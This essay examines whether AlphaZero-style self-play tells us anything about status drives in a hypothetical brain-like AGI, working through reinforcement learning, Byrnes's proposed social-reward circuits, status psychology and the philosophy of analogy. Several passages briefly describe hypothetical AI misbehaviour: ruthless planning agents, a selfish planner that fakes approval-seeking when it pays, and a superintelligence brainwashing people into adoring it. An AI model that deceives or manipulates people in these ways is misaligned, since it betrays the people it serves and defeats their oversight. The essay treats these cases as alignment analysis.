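# Game self-play agents and status drives in brain-like AGI: where the comparison fails and what survives

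## Self-play, brain-like AGI and status drives

Self-play trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by having it compete against current or past copies of itself. The best-known product of self-play is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in 2017. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn the way some researchers think the human brain does. A status drive is a desire to be highly regarded or deferred to for its own sake, not only for the benefits of rank.

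AlphaZero only competes, so people sometimes cite it as evidence of how a humanlike AGI would behave among rivals. Whether it is good evidence depends on what AlphaZero learned from, what a brain-like AGI would learn from, and what status is.

Three imaginary chess players illustrate these distinctions. Ana wants to win, Boris wants people to admire him for winning, and Clara wants the prize money. All three need to win, so they look for the same moves, and you could tell them apart only away from the board. A win that nobody hears about would satisfy Ana but give Boris nothing he wanted. A bribe larger than the prize might tempt Clara to lose the last round, but it would be useless to Ana.

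### How AlphaZero learned chess

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces self-play to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used self-play to train a backgammon program that reached the level of human experts. The method is attractive because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so even a small improvement shows up in the results.

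Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games at all. Its neural network started with random parameters, so its first moves were random too. From there the program went round the same loop:

1. The network takes the board position $s$ as input. It outputs a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a single number, $v$, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move.
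2. Before each move, the program searches ahead with 800 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The number of visits to each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
3. The program draws a move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, then repeats the search for the other side. One network plays both White and Black.
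4. When the game ends, the rules of chess supply the score $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Games that run past a maximum length count as draws.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

6. A new game begins from the starting position, with the updated network on both sides.

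The first term of the loss penalizes bad forecasts. If the network put $v$ at 0.4 and the player to move went on to lose, the error is $(-1 - 0.4)^2$, or 1.96, and the update lowers the estimate for such positions. The second term pulls the network's quick guesses $\mathbf{p}$ toward the probabilities from the search, so the network learns to propose immediately what previously took 800 simulations to find. Better guesses then improve the next search. The third term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

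For chess, DeepMind ran this loop for 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialized processors to generate games and another 64 to train the network. After about four hours, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 match games against Stockfish and drew the rest.

Much recent work on self-play concerns language models. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes Language Self-Play, a 2025 method in which a single model alternates between setting tasks and solving them. Most work of this kind uses code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Some still uses zero-sum contests, as earlier self-play did. For example, *SPADE* (2026) lists a method that trains a language model on an adversarial version of the word game Taboo.

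### Reward, value and the end of the game

AlphaZero is an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical signals called rewards. The field's terms fit board games so well that Plaat (2026) organizes the reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* around two-player games.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. AlphaZero has a fast policy, the network's move probabilities, and a slower, stronger policy, the move probabilities after the search.

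The *reward function* is the rule that assigns rewards during training. AlphaZero's gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, and nothing before that. Capturing a queen, playing an elegant combination or humiliating the opponent earns no reward. The reward function is part of the training setup and is distinct from whatever goals the trained agent ends up with.

The *value function*, here $v$, is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. A player who gives up a queen to force checkmate receives no reward at that moment, but an accurate value function rises. Because $v$ estimates an average, it doesn't capture some differences that a human player might care about. A position that leads to a win 70% of the time and a loss 30% of the time has a value of 0.4, and so does one that leads to a win 40% of the time and otherwise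 to a draw. Ana might prefer the second position because it is safer, but AlphaZero's training gives it no reason to.

An *episode* is one run of a task from start to end, after which the environment resets. For AlphaZero, an episode is one game, and the next game begins from the starting position.

Many reinforcement learning systems also use *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. The designer picks a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. AlphaZero trains its value estimate to predict $z$ without discounting, so a win on move 150 counts as much as a win on move 30.

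Chess is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss and their scores always add up to zero. In self-play the same network plays both sides, so its average score is zero however strong it becomes. Silver and colleagues therefore had to measure progress in separate evaluation games, from which they computed Elo ratings, the scale chess federations use to rank human players. The loss did not include the rating, and AlphaZero never received a reward for having a high one.

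AlphaZero's reward function therefore resembles Ana's wish rather than those of the other two chess players. Boris's wish requires other people who have opinions about him, and Clara's requires a world in which money buys things.

### What brain-like AGI would be

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses "brain-like AGI" for a system built on the same principles of learning and cognition as the human brain. His central claim about the brain in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) is that it runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. A model-based agent has a model of how the world responds to its actions, and plans by trying out actions in that model before taking them.

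So far this sounds a lot like AlphaZero, which also plans with a model, guided by a learned value function. That similarity is why people compare the two. But DeepMind gave AlphaZero a complete model in the form of the game's rules. A brain-like AGI would have to learn its model from experience, and that model would have to cover things as varied as kitchens, contracts and other people's tempers.

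A brain-like AGI would also never stop learning. DeepMind trained AlphaZero and then tested the finished network. Large language models are similar in that training changes their parameters and ordinary use does not. People have no such division between training and use. On Byrnes's account, someone who hears a stranger's name and uses it a minute later has just changed her brain. Byrnes treats this continual learning as essential to brain-like AGI. The label therefore depends on how a system works, and a language model does not qualify just by being very capable.

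The remaining ingredient is the reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem starts out knowing nothing and learns over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, sets the goals and supplies the reward signals. Byrnes places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and calls its contents innate drives, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". He thinks all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives.

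Byrnes's evidence comes partly from animals. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting and sociability. Applying this to human social motives is an extrapolation, though a natural one. He also argues from how the algorithms work. He writes that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of its games for itself, would produce random outputs forever if its programmers made the reward always zero.

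In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would write the reward function. Byrnes describes a slot in the source code where they can put whatever they like. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, he separates how the brain's learning algorithm works from what it rewards, and calls the two questions more or less independent. For example, one can study how a child learns not to touch a hot stove again without a full list of what the brain finds rewarding. A "brain-like" system could therefore learn exactly as humans do and still have no status drive, if its programmers didn't include one.

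Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and people disagree about whether the idea is sound. Byrnes holds that the cortex learns more or less from scratch. He says others, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would strongly disagree because they think evolution built specialized thinking modules into it. If they are right, copying the brain's learning algorithm would leave out much of what makes human minds work. Other critics find the concept incoherent because they think intelligence needs a body and a society. Byrnes replies that programmers could give an AGI a virtual or robotic body, and that large numbers of AGIs could form their own society. He estimates that brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but says it might be more or less than that.

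### Prestige and dominance

Writers use "status" in many different senses. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because they think that person can help them reach their own goals. This separates status from power, popularity and money, which often come with it. A supervisor who got the job through nepotism can have power over subordinates who do not respect him. A friend can be dear to everyone in a group and still have little say in it. Money brings status only where people value it, and only to someone who has more of it than those around them. Status also depends on the group, so the same person may be admired at a chess club and ridiculed at home.

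Under this definition, status depends on how valuable someone seems to others, which need not match how valuable that person is. This distinction matters for machines. A confident but weak chess player can enjoy high standing for quite a while, but confidence won't change the score that the rules assign to a lost position.

Anderson and colleagues describe what other researchers call *prestige*, rank that people give freely out of admiration, as opposed to *dominance*, rank obtained through force or threat. In a chess club, the veteran whom everyone asks for advice has prestige, while the building's owner, who reminds people that they can be thrown out, has dominance. Either may get the best table. The distinction goes back to the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who argued in 2001 that dominance is common among social animals but prestige is peculiar to humans, because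 humans depend so heavily on learning from one another. On this theory, people defer to the skilled in exchange for the chance to stay close and learn.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that humans use both routes. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, review experiments in which infants six to ten months old already expect the larger or stronger party to get its way. Before their first birthday, infants also seem to grasp that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (2019) reports both kinds of ranking among adults in groups that had formed on their own. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (2026), every study that measured both routes and carefully separated overlapping measures has found them distinct.

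Researchers agree less about how much coercion still matters. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, distinguish theories that base human rank on competence, theories that base it on conflict, and theories that allow for both routes. Zeng and colleagues include that paper among work that questions whether dominance does much to structure human rank. They think it still does, but they grant that weapons, language and social norms have made bullying harder. They also point out that the two routes overlap in practice, because an admired leader gains loyal followers who can punish people.

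Prestige alone can produce a steep hierarchy. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) put 800 people into 80 groups of ten and had them judge whether a screen of 80 dots held more blue or more yellow. After ten rounds alone, each participant spent 40 rounds making a judgment and then choosing a group member to copy. A table showed how often the group had copied each anonymous member, along with that member's recent accuracy. Influence became concentrated in a few people, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is total concentration. At the sensitivity to prestige the researchers estimated, someone with a prestige score of 9 carries nearly seven times the weight of someone with a score of 4, other things being equal.

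Participants in this experiment had no way to threaten each other. The researchers paid them for their own accuracy and for the accuracy of the people they copied, so being copied earned them nothing. The hierarchy formed because followers were looking for good information, and it would have formed even if the people at the top didn't care about being there.

The same experiment may help explain a puzzling result from the 2019 study, which found that neither prestige nor dominance in its groups was related to knowledge of the task. That result fits poorly with the theory that people defer in order to learn. In the dot experiment, prestige tracked accuracy well when participants could see how members had done over their last ten rounds. When they could see only the last round, they relied on prestige more than three times as heavily as on accuracy, and prestige was only weakly linked to real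 skill. Prestige may follow skill only where people have enough opportunity to observe that skill.

### Wanting rank and using it

None of this shows that people want status for its own sake, but Anderson and colleagues argue that they do. In the research they review, people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them. People monitor their standing, prefer company in which it is higher, and react strongly when something threatens it. The pattern holds across cultures, ages and personalities, and the need to belong does not seem to account for it. Other psychologists leave status off their lists of basic motives. Some cite findings that power and financial success predict happiness only weakly, but Anderson and colleagues answer that neither is the same as status.

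Their case has a weakness, though, as evidence for an innate drive. They expect a universal desire for status partly because status brings attention, influence and access to scarce goods everywhere. But a creature with ordinary appetites, an ability to plan well and no status drive would also notice these benefits and seek rank to get them, just as Clara seeks a high rating because tournaments with large prizes invite only highly rated players.

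Byrnes's *Social status part 2/2* explains the difference with an analogy about cliffs. People avoid falling off cliffs partly because they can work out what would happen, and partly because they evolved a fear of heights. These are separate mechanisms, and each can produce avoidance without the other. People have no innate fear of guns but learn not to play with loaded ones, and many recoil from large spiders they know are harmless.

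Byrnes thinks both mechanisms apply to status. Getting one's way is useful whatever one wants, so everyone has some reason to seek influence. He also thinks innate drives contribute, although he doubts that there is a drive to lead as such. He proposes one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared. His later idea of Approval Reward, an innate reward that fires when someone who matters to us seems to feel good about us, belongs with the first. The drive to feel feared is the more unusual suggestion, since Anderson and colleagues know of few if any scholars who think humans have a basic need to gain influence through intimidation.

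In reinforcement learning terms, Boris has admiration in his reward function. Clara has it, at most, in her value function, because applause has so often preceded payment that she has learned to count it as a good sign. Chess programs learn the value of pieces in the same way. Silver and colleagues mention earlier work by Don Beal and Martin Smith, who started a program with random values for the chess pieces and let it learn better ones by self-play alone. Such a program learns to assign a high value to a queen only because having one tends to lead to winning. If the rules changed so that the side with a queen lost, further training would teach the program to get rid of its queen as fast as possible.

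Clara's fondness for applause should fade in the same way if the prizes stopped and she kept learning, but Boris's would not. While the prizes continue, it is very hard to tell from their behavior which is which.

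## Three inferences from self-play to status-seeking AGI

AlphaZero plays every game to win, does nothing outside the game, and learned its strategies without data from human games. People can draw at least three conclusions about status-seeking AGI from facts like these. Writers seldom spell out the steps, so the arguments below are reconstructions unless attributed to a named author.

The *containment inference* starts from the fact that AlphaZero never leaves the board:

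1. Self-play agents compete hard inside their game and leave everything outside it alone.
2. They stay inside because the game contains every action they can take and everything that affects their reward.
3. People could build an arena, a bounded contest such as a chess league, that did the same for a brain-like AGI.
4. Therefore, people could confine an AGI's status rivalry to arenas.

The second premise combines two reasons, and one can hold without the other. A dog may stay in the yard because everything it likes is there or because there is a fence, and we can't tell which until the gate is open. Both reasons apply to AlphaZero, because it can only output moves and only the result of the game earns a reward.

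Byrnes accepts part of this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he writes that he is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. But he doesn't conclude that a ruthless AGI would be safe if its task were to play chess. He thinks reinforcement learning agents that plan ahead are ruthless by default, and that nobody yet knows how to build a powerful one that isn't.

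Games may also provide too little evidence to justify either comfort or alarm. The World Economic Forum (2017) published a commentary on an experiment in which game-playing agents learned to shoot. Its author doubted that the experiment showed anything, since it was only a game, but would not have volunteered to face a robot in a real-life version. If behavior in a game is no evidence of behavior elsewhere, it also can't show that rivalry would stay within the game.

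The *reward inference* starts from what AlphaZero lacks:

1. AlphaZero's reward function pays only for results, and training gave AlphaZero no kindness, hatred or envy.
2. Training gave it none because a reinforcement learning agent comes to want something for its own sake only if the reward function supplies it. Anything else the agent learns to value is a means.
3. A brain-like AGI would acquire its wants in the same way, from a reward function that its programmers wrote.
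4. Therefore, a brain-like AGI would have social motives, including a status drive, only if its reward function supplied them.

Byrnes comes close to making this argument himself, though mostly about kindness. He relies more on how reinforcement learning works than on AlphaZero, which he uses as an illustration. In a separate online debate, he listed status-seeking with pride, guilt, revenge and affection, all of which he traces to innate reactions.

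The *emergence inference* starts from what AlphaZero discovered for itself:

1. Agents that compete develop strategies, and sometimes rankings, that nobody programmed.
2. These develop because an agent that outdoes its rivals collects more reward, whatever the reward is for.
3. A brain-like AGI would have rivals, and high standing would help it against them.
4. Therefore, a brain-like AGI would seek status even without a status drive.

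A small experiment supports the part about strategies. DeepMind (2017) had two agents collect apples for reward in a shared world. Each agent could also hit the other with a beam that temporarily removed it from the game. The programmers supplied the beam but gave no reward for using it. The agents learned to coexist peacefully when apples were plentiful and to use the beam when apples were scarce, because a removed rival couldn't pick any. However, using the beam to get more apples isn't the same as seeking rank.

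One of Byrnes's critics reached the emergence inference's conclusion with a different argument. The critic argued that because the real world, unlike a video game, has no score, any capable learner needs curiosity and a general drive to gain influence over its surroundings, known as empowerment. Around other people, that drive leads to status-seeking. Byrnes thinks that in humans the drive for status leads to the drive for influence instead. His example of a social motive that people don't reason their way into was revenge. People feel a burning desire for it, and some pursue it even when it ruins everything else they want. The critic answered that revenge is just planning while angry, and that only the anger and the ability to plan are innate.

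Both thought that programmers could build a competent agent without the innate circuitry for anger or empathy. Byrnes pointed out that social drives vary enormously among people, including between sociopaths and everyone else, and that people with very different drives can be smart and effective. They disagreed about whether status-seeking would emerge on its own if programmers left it out.

### Reassurance, warning and choice

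If the containment inference is sound, a rivalrous AGI is mainly a problem for whoever designs the contests. If the emergence inference is sound, the problem arises wherever an AGI has rivals, and leaving out the status drive won't remove it. If the reward inference is sound, the problem is one for the people who write the reward function.

The reward and emergence inferences could both be true. Programmers who leave out a status drive won't get an AGI like Boris, who wants admiration for its own sake, but they may still get one like Clara, who wants rank for the prize money. There may also be more than one status drive. In a comment on his post *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes suggests that sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward, but that the separate drive behind dominance-seeking may be strong in some of them. If he is right, programmers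 would have at least two status-related drives to include or leave out.

Containment and emergence are harder to reconcile. Containment means that agents compete only within the game, while emergence means that they take any advantage they can find. We can't use chess to decide between them because AlphaZero had no advantage to find outside the game.

Even if designers get to choose, the choice may be hard. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the reward function by far the most important place to intervene. He lists status-seeking, bloodlust and teenage angst among the human traits we probably don't want in an AGI. But he is interested in including some form of Approval Reward, because he thinks it gives people pride in being honest and helpful. He thinks it also makes them want prestige.

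Byrnes presents the problem as a dialogue between an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist warns that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains to let them adore it even more. The optimist grants that Approval Reward produces some desires of this kind, but says it also produces pride in one's own virtues. People can care, for example, how they would look to a cartoon character, which can't be brainwashed. Byrnes tentatively thinks such pride can survive great differences in power, but only in a certain kind of setup. A programmer who accepted the reward inference would therefore still have to work out how to produce the pride without the desire to brainwash people.

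### Would AlphaZero learn kindness?

Byrnes defended the reasoning behind the reward inference in an online forum exchange about whether an AGI would be kind if nothing in its source code or training led it to be. A commenter replied that training includes data, and that an AI would probably learn in part from real interactions among many agents. The commenter would be surprised if such interactions could settle only into a world where everyone was a sociopath and nobody could reliably signal kindness.

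Byrnes considered several ways that kindness might arise. A language model might pick it up by imitating people, though he took no position on this. A search resembling evolution might discover a reward function that produced kindness. He thought this would be a substantive argument if developers worked that way, but he thought they probably wouldn't, because such searches require an enormous amount of computation and programmers can write reward functions themselves.

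He argued that a reinforcement learning agent would not become kind just from having others around. In his view, intrinsic kindness has to be in the reward function, and a learned world model and value function won't produce it. AlphaZero would not learn kindness even if it trained among other agents instead of copies of itself. He compared this to how people relate to pocket calculators. We learn with calculators around us and come to appreciate them, use them skillfully and repair them, but we don't feel deeply connected to them.

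The commenter objected that AlphaZero plays a zero-sum game, so nobody should expect it to learn cooperation, regardless of what is true about kindness. They proposed a different game on a Go board, in which some agents try to win and others try to make a smiley face of black stones on a white background. The commenter thought an agent trained on that game would learn what the others wanted and find ways to reach its own goal that also let them reach theirs.

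Byrnes answered that AlphaZero doesn't develop hatred and envy either, and added that the conversation was getting silly. He wasn't sure he understood the smiley-face game, but he expected the agent to learn only to anticipate the other side's moves. It would have no reason to accommodate the other side's preferences unless the other side could take revenge. He also cited craft brewers and their yeast as a relationship that is not zero-sum but still involves nothing like kindness. Brewers feed their yeast and keep it at a comfortable temperature because they want beer.

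The commenter is right about AlphaZero, and a little algebra shows that Byrnes's point about hatred doesn't rescue the example. Let $u$ be a player's expected score, so that the opponent's is $-u$. Suppose the player also cares about the opponent's score, with a weight $w$ that is positive for kindness and negative for hatred or envy. The player then tries to maximize

$$u + w(-u) = (1 - w)u$$

For any $w$ below 1, the move that maximizes $u$ also maximizes $(1-w)u$, so a fairly kind player, an indifferent player and a hateful player would all choose the same moves. Only a player who cared more about the opponent's score than its own would try to lose. We can't tell from AlphaZero's games whether it is mildly kind or intensely hateful, so the games aren't evidence that training produced neither kindness nor hatred.

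The remaining argument, from mechanism, is that nothing in AlphaZero's training process favors goodwill toward the opponent. The yeast example extends this argument to cases where both sides gain, because it shows that mutual benefit can explain good treatment without kindness.

It deals less well with the commenter's remark about signaling. Yeast can't find out why its brewer looks after it, but agents that could examine each other's motives might refuse to deal with anyone whose kindness was only a means, which would make real kindness an advantage. In another discussion, Byrnes argued that an ideal selfish planner could get whatever people gain from Approval Reward, and possibly more, by pretending to have that reward only when pretending served its interests, but this works only as long as the pretense is convincing.

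Byrnes has also used AlphaZero to show how much depends on the reward function. AlphaZero's scoring rule is tiny, but the trained network's judgments about positions contain millions of bits of detail. If the programmers had reversed the sign of the reward, training would have produced very different preferences. He argues by analogy that the brain's innate reward function might take only dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, yet changing it in a newborn would produce an adult with very different preferences.

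The person he was debating thought that reversing the sign was an unrepresentative change and that the training data mattered more than the algorithm. Both of them could be partly right. Other things could matter even if the reward function matters a great deal, but the reward inference needs the stronger claim that social motives come *only* from the reward function.

### When a difference defeats an analogy

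AlphaZero and a brain-like AGI would differ in many ways, and philosophers of science have looked for ways to tell which differences matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between a *source* and a *target*. It then infers that because the source has some further feature, the target probably has that feature or a similar one. In the three inferences, the source is a self-play agent and the target is a brain-like AGI.

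Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge arguments from analogy. "Has the same color as" and "is congruent with" are logically alike, since both relations are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. But the fact that swans of the same color often gather in groups is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. A resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, yet the earlier Mars was probably more hospitable because cold hinders life.

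The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The source and target must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the feature at issue, and the target must not be known to differ in anything essential to the source. For example, an analogy to flowing fluid helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. Hesse judged that this analogy became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

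Her conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin suggested that metal points might attract lightning, as they attracted electricity in the laboratory, because lightning and electricity were alike in a dozen other ways. He knew of no causal connection between those similarities and the attraction. Which properties are essential also depends on the argument. Rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions, but the fact that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter is still a good reason to guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area.

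Paul Bartha's 2010 account therefore makes the test depend on the particular inference. It requires a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the further feature. It also requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so there must be no critical difference between source and target. In the geometry example, the prior association is the proof about rectangles. A difference between rectangles and boxes is critical only if it removes something the proof uses.

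Applying this takes judgment and knowledge of the subject. John Norton, another philosopher of science, argues that particular facts justify each analogy and that no general rule could do so. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formal schema exists.

In each inference, the second premise is the prior association, and the third is that this association carries over to a brain-like AGI. A difference between self-play agents and a brain-like AGI defeats the inference only if the association depends on the feature that differs. Even then, the conclusion might be true for some other reason. For example, guards at the exits might keep an AGI's rivalry inside an arena, even if chess gave us no reason to expect it to stay there.

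The difference between silicon and neurons is harmless by this test. AlphaZero ran on computer chips, while human status-seeking depends on brain cells. A brain-like AGI would presumably run on chips too, so the objection applies mainly to arguments that use evidence from humans. The explanation for AlphaZero's lack of envy refers to a reward function, a learning rule and a great many games, none of which requires silicon. Someone with unlimited paper and time could do the same calculations by hand and get the same network.

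What an agent is made of would matter to other inferences. Chips work much faster than neurons, which could affect how quickly an AGI climbs a hierarchy. The material might also matter if a status drive had to involve conscious feeling and only living cells could feel. The three inferences are about what an agent pursues, so they don't depend on whether the agent can feel.

The three main differences need more attention, because each one touches something that a prior association relied on.

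| Difference | Premise it threatens | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A game score versus a social reward | Reward inference: a brain-like AGI would acquire its wants in the same way as AlphaZero | The rules compute AlphaZero's score from the board. A social reward depends partly on what the agent has learned about other people's feelings. |
| Games that reset versus a continuous life | Containment inference: an arena could do for an AGI what the game does for AlphaZero | A new chess game starts with nothing at stake from the last one. An AGI could carry a reputation or a grudge out of the arena. |
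| A closed simulator versus an open world | Containment inference: an arena could hold every available action and everything that affects reward | An AGI might influence the judges, the audience or the rules. |
| | Emergence inference: high standing would help an AGI against its rivals | Game designers decide which moves exist. In an open world, an AGI might do better by avoiding its rivals or trading with them. |

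## A game score and a social reward

Comparing AlphaZero's reward with human drives raises three separate questions: whether the reward function changes during training, whether it responds to the outside world or to the agent's own learned concepts, and whether the trained agent wants what the function rewards. People often treat these as one question when they say that AlphaZero has a fixed reward while humans learn their drives. AlphaZero and a brain-like AGI could be alike in one of these respects and differ in another.

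### Changes in the reward function

AlphaZero's reward function stayed the same throughout training. Byrnes thinks human reward circuitry is largely fixed too, in that experience doesn't rewrite its basic rules. A sandwich is more rewarding before lunch than after it, but only because hunger is an input to those rules.

Experience can still determine what the rules apply to. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, baby geese learn to follow a conspicuous object, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot or a box. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes sketches how a brain might do this. During those hours, a crude innate detector finds something roughly mother-like and trains another circuit to recognize it. The training then stops permanently, and afterward the gosling gets an innate reward for being near that object.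 Byrnes considers this design plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to decide whether such learning should ever stop. Suppose they label examples of honest and dishonest behavior, and the AGI learns a gut reaction to each. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that both options have a serious drawback. If the reactions keep updating, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If the reactions stop updating, they will lose their original meaning as the AGI's understanding of the world changes. He leans toward continued updating, which is what people do.

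### Rewards for thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on visible behavior and the state of the world. AlphaZero's reward function fits this definition because it depends only on the board. While choosing a move, AlphaZero may search through many lines that end in checkmate, but these only affect which move it picks and earn it no reward.

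Humans can get a reward just by thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an important person who says something confusing to you. An hour later you realize it was a compliment and feel pleasure, although nothing around you has changed.

Byrnes uses fear of spiders as another example of why a brain might work this way. The brainstem can detect a big spider in view, at least roughly, from its shape and movement, but it can't detect one behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider produced negative reward, you could close your eyes and feel better, and over time you would learn that unseen spiders are fine. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain has learned predictors that feed into the reward function. They learn to associate thoughts of spiders with alarm, and can later set off alarm from the thought alone. Thinking about an unseen spider then produces real negative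 reward, so the fear lasts.

AlphaZero's value function also generalizes from one position to another, but this generalization doesn't alter the reward. However highly the network rates a position, $z$ stays the same, and training lowers the network's estimate if the position turns out to be lost.

This difference doesn't neatly separate machines from brains. Some reinforcement learning programs receive a curiosity reward for encountering something new, which depends on what the program has already learned. Byrnes cites curiosity rewards as an exception to behaviorist rewards, though a fairly rare one in textbooks. The programmers of a brain-like AGI could write either kind of reward function.

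### The symbol grounding problem

A detector like the one for spiders isn't enough to produce social rewards. In Byrnes's example, an acquaintance named Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. To feel hurt, you have to understand the remark, which takes knowledge of Rita, politics, grammar and what people hint at, all learned after birth. According to Byrnes, the cortex stores this knowledge as a huge collection of unlabeled patterns, and your genes can't specify which of them will come to represent Rita's contempt.

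Learning alone can't explain the connection, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when its answer is right. Something has to recognize the insult as an insult before the algorithm can learn to expect one. Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*. The brain has to connect symbols it learned to innate reactions that aren't defined in terms of those symbols.

This is why Byrnes denies that evolution made "status" itself an innate goal. Status has no characteristic shape, sound or smell. To reward it directly, the innate circuitry would have to find the concept of status among the unlabeled patterns, and some people may not have that concept. In an online discussion, he described a boy, Bob, who at lunch wants to sit at the cool kids' table and at dinner dreams of being a movie star. We can describe both desires as status-seeking, but Bob may never have noticed that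 they have anything in common. Similarly, a caveman could plan to eat meat on some days and vegetables on others without having a general idea of eating. He only needs something in his brain that makes both plans attractive.

### How Approval Reward would work

Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Innate circuitry can't interpret a thought about a saxophone, but it can interpret pleasure, pain and arousal, because it helps to produce them. A social drive could therefore work by responding to what other people seem to feel. The proposed circuit has several parts:

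1. *Noticing a person.* Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact by switching on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person." Learned predictors can switch on the same signal when nobody is there.
2. *Reading a feeling.* For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to the state of its own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is probably the other person's. A predictor that learned from your own pleasure and displeasure now translates this into a signal that the innate circuitry can use.
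3. *Connecting the feeling to you.* The circuit responds most strongly when someone looks at you, turns toward you or says "hey" to get your attention. People who do these things are usually thinking about you. A reward for other people's pleasure therefore becomes, in large part, a reward for their pleasure *in you*.
4. *Choosing the sign.* Another signal registers whether you see the person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's displeasure is unpleasant. For an enemy, it is the other way round.
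5. *Weighting by arousal.* Encounters that feel important cause a brief jump in bodily arousal, which makes the reward or punishment larger.

The predictor in the second part has to stop learning while it responds to other people. Otherwise, it would learn not to respond to a stranger's delight, because that delight is a poor guide to the state of your own body.

Ignoring complications, we can write the result as

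$$r = s \cdot a \cdot p$$

where $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, $s$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and $a$ is arousal. Byrnes uses the name Approval Reward for cases in which the other person is a friend and is thinking about you. If the friend is thinking about something else, he calls it Sympathy Reward. He thinks a separate circuit of similar design produces the drive to feel feared.

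Byrnes used to think that we want approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks the strength of that desire depends on how high-stakes it feels to deal with them, so people may react strongly to praise from a boss they only mildly like. His nine-year-old son tried endlessly to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolized him. Admiration and high stakes often go together, which makes the two theories hard to tell apart.

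Nobody has identified this circuit in a brain. Byrnes guesses that the signal for thinking of a person comes from a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. He also guesses that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of cells that inhibit each other, by analogy with the hypothalamus groups active in hunger and in fullness. Arousal is better understood. Byrnes attributes it mainly to the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons whose activity can rise and fall within half a second.

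The evidence from animals is at most suggestive. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only one they are friendly with. Byrnes acknowledges that they might just find the companion's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require them to represent its feelings. He is confident about the general division between learned and innate parts of the brain, but he describes his specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best."

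### The same win before different audiences

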